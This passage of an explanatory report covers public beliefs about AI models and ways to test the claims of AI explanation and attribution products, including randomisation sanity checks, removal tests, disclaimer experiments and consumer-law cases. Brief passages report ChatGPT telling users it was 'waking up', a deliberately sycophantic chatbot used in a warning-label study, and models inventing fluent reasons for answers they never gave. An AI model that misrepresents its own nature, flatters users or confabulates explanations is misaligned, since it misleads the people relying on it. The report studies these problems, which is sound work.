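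The belief that models are humanlike could come from films, but Pew's figure of 8% isn't evidence of that, because a person can think of *The Terminator* first without believing that ChatGPT resembles it. The belief could also come from news coverage. Lin cites a study that found humanlike language becoming more common in computer science papers and even stronger in news reports about them. Some of the wording that critics blame on marketing may therefore have started with researchers, whose use of such language McDermott complained about in 1976.

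People may also form beliefs about models from using the products. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. Using it may have led them to this belief, or people who already found ChatGPT humanlike may have used it more. Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern among people who had watched the companion video. Those who had already worked with Theta's answers rated models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who hadn't. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, so a better assistant might not have had this effect.

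A chatbot's own text is sometimes the likely cause of what people believe about it. In Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?*, a researcher describes how dozens of ChatGPT users wrote early in 2025 to ask whether the model was conscious, after reading in its replies that it was "waking up". OpenAI had not advertised this, but the company trains the model and so has some control over how it describes itself.

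### Consequences in practice

Misplaced trust has led to court cases. The New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real, a check that would have worked with a database. In another case that Lin cites, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be separately responsible. Treating the chatbot as an agent in its own right could have left the customer with nobody to hold to account.

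Some people make the opposite mistake and assume that every output is a copy or a collage, as the artists who sued over Stable Diffusion did. Lin finds a milder form of this mistake in academic publishers' rules for authors. SAGE, for example, warns that models could reproduce "significant text chunks" without citation. This can happen, as the experiments on novels showed, but Lin argues that the warning distracts from a more common problem, which is models paraphrasing someone's argument or borrowing its structure without credit. Nobody appears to have counted how often a similarity search has led to a false accusation of copying.

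Distrust can be just as poorly founded. When Li and Aral showed people identical information, those told that AI had generated it trusted it less and were less willing to share it. The evidence on sharing is firmer, because the difference in trust was the only main result whose statistical significance changed in a further check. Colouring passages according to the AI's confidence also lowered trust, even when the colours marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones. A company that is open about its product's uncertainty may therefore lose some of its users' trust.

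People who misunderstand how a model works can also find an ordinary error alarming. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* reports a 2025 finding by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro that people with a computer science background, or a lot of experience with language models, treated a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted of its own accord. They found this uncanny, and it made them more afraid of AI in general.

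## How explanation claims can be tested and corrected

Journalists can check some explanation products without seeing any code by submitting inputs whose right answers they already know. Other tests require access to the model, so only the company or a regulator that can demand access can run them. Several tests can show that a company doesn't have the evidence to support its claim, though none can prove that an explanation is right.

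### Inputs with no true answer

A brain-imaging study scanned a dead salmon, which had no thoughts to detect, so any activity the analysis found had to be an error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar check for AI, in which the whole explanation method is run on something that can't contain what the method looks for, to see whether it still reports a finding.

A tester could mix 100 camera photographs that were not in an image generator's training data with 100 generated pictures and run them all through an attribution tool. If the tool lists "sources" for the photographs with scores as high as those for the generated pictures, then a high score isn't evidence that a picture has a source. Testers could check a tool that traces text in the same way, using paragraphs written by people. For chatbots, a tester with developer access could insert an answer the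 model never gave into a conversation record and ask the model why it gave that answer. If the model produces a fluent reason, its reasons for real answers deserve little weight.

A company may object that its tool isn't meant for such inputs, as Chroma did about Stable Attribution. The company would then have to show that the scores mean something different for the intended inputs. A tool can also pass the test by answering "no source found" and still be wrong about real outputs.

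### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a test for explanations of image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. A saliency map highlights the parts of the picture that supposedly led to the answer. The test has three steps:

1. Make a map for a trained model.
2. Replace the model's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back.
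3. Make the map again and compare.

If the map stays the same after random numbers replace the model's learned values, it can't be explaining what the model learned. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures, trained a new model until it had memorised the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

Two of the methods the researchers tested, Gradients and GradCAM, passed. Two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using the model. People find such maps convincing because they would also look at the outline of a bird. With some other methods, the bird remained visible after much of the network was randomised,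 although the parts counting for and against the answer had changed completely. Testers should therefore compare the maps' numerical values as well as their appearance.

A similarity search that never uses the image generator will always fail this test, because randomising the generator can't change the search results for a given picture.

Sparse autoencoders often do badly on this test too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that in many settings, features from random language models scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained ones. *SAEBench* (2025) found more encouraging results. The trained model did only slightly better than the random one on automated interpretability, but much better on most of the measures that use labelled examples.

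In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

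One of the partly random versions could still turn its features up to about 37 degrees from their random starting directions, so it could still learn something. The team's other experiment is harder to dismiss. They made artificial data from 3,200 known features and tested whether four kinds of autoencoder could recover them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Anthropic's figure of 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet also measures variation, so it doesn't measure how many of the features were correct.

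### Removing the named cause

The most direct way to test an explanation is to remove the claimed cause and run the system again. This leave-one-out test is slow for training data but quick for a web page that a chatbot read.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a hotel and cites a page on a review site. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so to test whether the page affected the recommendation, a tester asks 20 times with the page and 20 times without it. For comparison, she also asks 20 times with only a different page removed. If the chatbot recommends the hotel 18, 17 and 18 times respectively, the cited page made little or no difference. If it instead recommends the hotel only four times without the cited page, the page clearly affected the recommendation.

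A failed test shows that the output didn't need the named cause, but the cause may still have contributed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a "hydra effect" inside models, in which other pathways compensate when researchers disable one. Training images can also substitute for one another, like the ten photographs of the red lighthouse. The company can then remove the likely substitutes together. If the output changes, it can attribute the change to the group but not to any one member.

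### Comparing two methods

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that studies of very small models have found many incompatible explanations that fit the same behaviour equally well. A company that shows only one explanation may therefore have picked it from many without telling users.

A tester can check whether two attribution methods agree by running both on the same 100 outputs and counting how many of their top ten sources match. Most of the image attribution methods that Serrà and colleagues compared would have few matches. If one method attributes 30% of a song to the Beatles and another attributes 5%, at least one figure is wrong or the two measure different things. The company then needs other evidence, such as a removal test, to justify using its own figure. Agreement is less informative, particularly between similar methods, because two similarity searches can easily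 make the same mistake.

### Rewriting a product sentence

Bria sells image generators along with a system for paying the people whose pictures it trained on. On Bria's *Attribution Technology* page, the company writes that the system "searches for similarity patterns between the output and the training set". Further down, the same search has become a measurement of influence. If similarity is the only evidence, the sentence needs rewriting:

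- **Before:** "Maps which training content influenced the output"
- **After:** "Lists the training images most similar to the output in composition, style, objects and texture. Similarity does not show that an image influenced the output."

The new version specifies the measurement and rules out the most likely misreading. Bria also advertises that identical outputs always get identical attribution. That consistency is useful for accounting, but it suggests that an identical picture drawn by hand would get the same list of "influences". Bria could keep its original sentence if it published removal tests that supported it.

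A caveat also has to be where people will see it. The OLMoTrace paper warns in its limitations section that matching documents shouldn't be read as causes of the model's output, but someone clicking on a highlighted phrase isn't reading the paper. Lincroft and colleagues argue that a caveat "delivered separately from the result will not be read alongside it", and they put an explanation of what each view does and doesn't show next to that view.

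This advice is sensible, but little direct evidence supports it. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) compared disclaimers in small type, in bold and in a banner at the top, and found no significant difference in how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. This was a school student's exploratory study of 52 participants, and the measure was poor, since people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who saw the bold one.

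### Whether disclaimers work

General warnings about AI errors have a weak record. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, had people read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's own warning that it "can make mistakes" did not significantly change people's trust in AI or their acceptance of the article's claims. A longer passage about why AI makes errors lowered their trust, but the article still influenced them. In a second experiment, correcting the misinformation itself reduced its influence. By analogy, a specific correction such as "These images may have had no influence on your picture" should work better than "AI can make mistakes", though the study didn't test explanations of outputs.

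Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered two measures of trust by 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. People's belief that they were right fell by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The title overstates the contrast, because the data are also compatible with a small effect on that belief. The banner had no clear effect on people's willingness to repair the relationship.

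Warnings can also discourage people from following good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer questions before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. They tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left out the final answer. These measures tended to make people follow both wrong and right advice less often. Only the disclaimer helped people tell when to follow the advice, and it helped on law-school reasoning questions but not on estimates of how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, telling people to stay sceptical and check each piece of AI advice helped in one of four experiments. Disclaimers on medical advice had mixed effects in *But it sounded confident*.

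*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a caveat about an explanation. In the study, 418 people in the UK saw an AI's predictions about skin cancer, along with maps of the image areas that had supposedly influenced each prediction. One group learned beforehand that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change both the prediction and the map. This information had small, inconsistent effects on how well people's trust matched the system's accuracy.

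The data only partly support Ventura and colleagues' conclusion that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and accuracy, compared with 3% for the introduction. But accuracy differed between the sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same trust rating. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained 5.4%.

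### Letting people experiment on a model

People can also test a model for themselves. PatchLens, a website that Lincroft and colleagues presented in November 2026, adapts two interpretability techniques for people without a background in AI. The logit lens shows which words a model's internal state is closest to at each layer. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another.

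In one exercise, a learner enters two unfinished sentences, one about which city the Eiffel Tower is in and one about the Colosseum, then drags a cell from the first sentence's grid to the second's. The model's answer for the Colosseum changes from Rome to Paris. This shows that the copied state was enough to change the answer for that pair of prompts, but not that the model stores the fact only there.

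The team randomly assigned 61 people to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions. PatchLens users got 7.44 right on average and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants took no test beforehand, so the study can't show how much anyone learned.

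The clearest difference was that 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 others. Three PatchLens users adapted an exercise showing that the model can use only the information in its prompt and parameters. One asked, "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". PatchLens users also found the work slightly less mentally demanding (a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 8).

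But the PatchLens group was among its weakest at distinguishing producing an answer from retrieving one, the confusion behind the popular belief that chatbots look answers up in a database. The group also rated its understanding about as highly as the other group did, despite scoring lower. A hands-on demonstration may make people feel that they understand a model without correcting that belief. Lincroft and colleagues also cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works didn't stop people from following its wrong advice, and made them ignore its right advice more often.

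### Advertising, consumer and securities law

In the United States, advertisers need evidence for factual claims before they make them. In April 2025, the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate when independent testing put the figure at 53%. The final order bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them, according to the FTC. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

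The FTC's complaint also alleged that Workado's model was trained to classify only academic writing, although the company said it had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The evidence an AI company needs is still unsettled, but Crowell & Moring expects it to include information about testing and training (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*, 2025).

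The advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division. Jacobs, in *Apple, Google, Microsoft, and Samsung revise advertising over exaggerated AI claims*, reports what changed after it looked into their advertising:

- Apple made clearer which AI features were already available. It had advertised some unfinished ones as "available now", and the Division found its small print inadequate.
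- Google removed a video after questions about whether it showed its Gemini assistant's real speed and performance.
- Microsoft dropped a page saying that an assistant worked "seamlessly across all your data". It also made clear that its productivity figures came from what users said in surveys.
- Samsung stopped saying that a refrigerator "automatically recognizes what's in your fridge". The camera could identify 33 foods, and only if they were clearly visible.

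Microsoft's second change is a good model for explanation products, because it kept the figures and corrected what they measured.

Securities law protects investors rather than users. In *Inflated AI claims are under fire—and the regulatory reckoning is coming*, Weiner (2026), a lawyer who heads a securities litigation practice, counts 51 AI-related class actions in five years, most of which included claims that a company had overstated its AI's capabilities. Weiner also describes the cases US regulators brought in March 2024 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over AI claims they allegedly couldn't support. An attribution start-up could face similar legal action if it told investors that it measured influence when it measured only similarity.

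The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics if they are likely to affect a consumer's decision. The UK has similar rules in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. According to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*, Italy's competition authority has applied this kind of law to free chatbots, on the grounds that choosing one is still a "commercial decision". BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* reports that the authority had objected that DeepSeek's notice, "AI-generated, for reference only", was too generic.

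On 30 April 2026, Reuters reported that DeepSeek, Mistral and the company behind NOVA AI had agreed to add permanent disclaimers about false answers. The new warnings are in Italian, directly beneath the chat window, and link to further explanation, according to GRC Report's *Italy Presses AI Firms to Put “Hallucination” Risks Front & Center*. They are easier to find than the old ones, but the experiments give little reason to expect them to change people's beliefs much. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing false answers, which may do more good.

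None of these actions appears to have been about an explanation of why a model produced a particular output. Most were about performance, availability or the risk of errors. The Workado complaint comes close because it covered what the model was trained on, but the order deals with claims about how well the product works. Still, the American rule on evidence isn't limited to claims about performance. If a company advertises that its tool shows which images influenced a picture, the FTC could ask what happened when the company removed those images.
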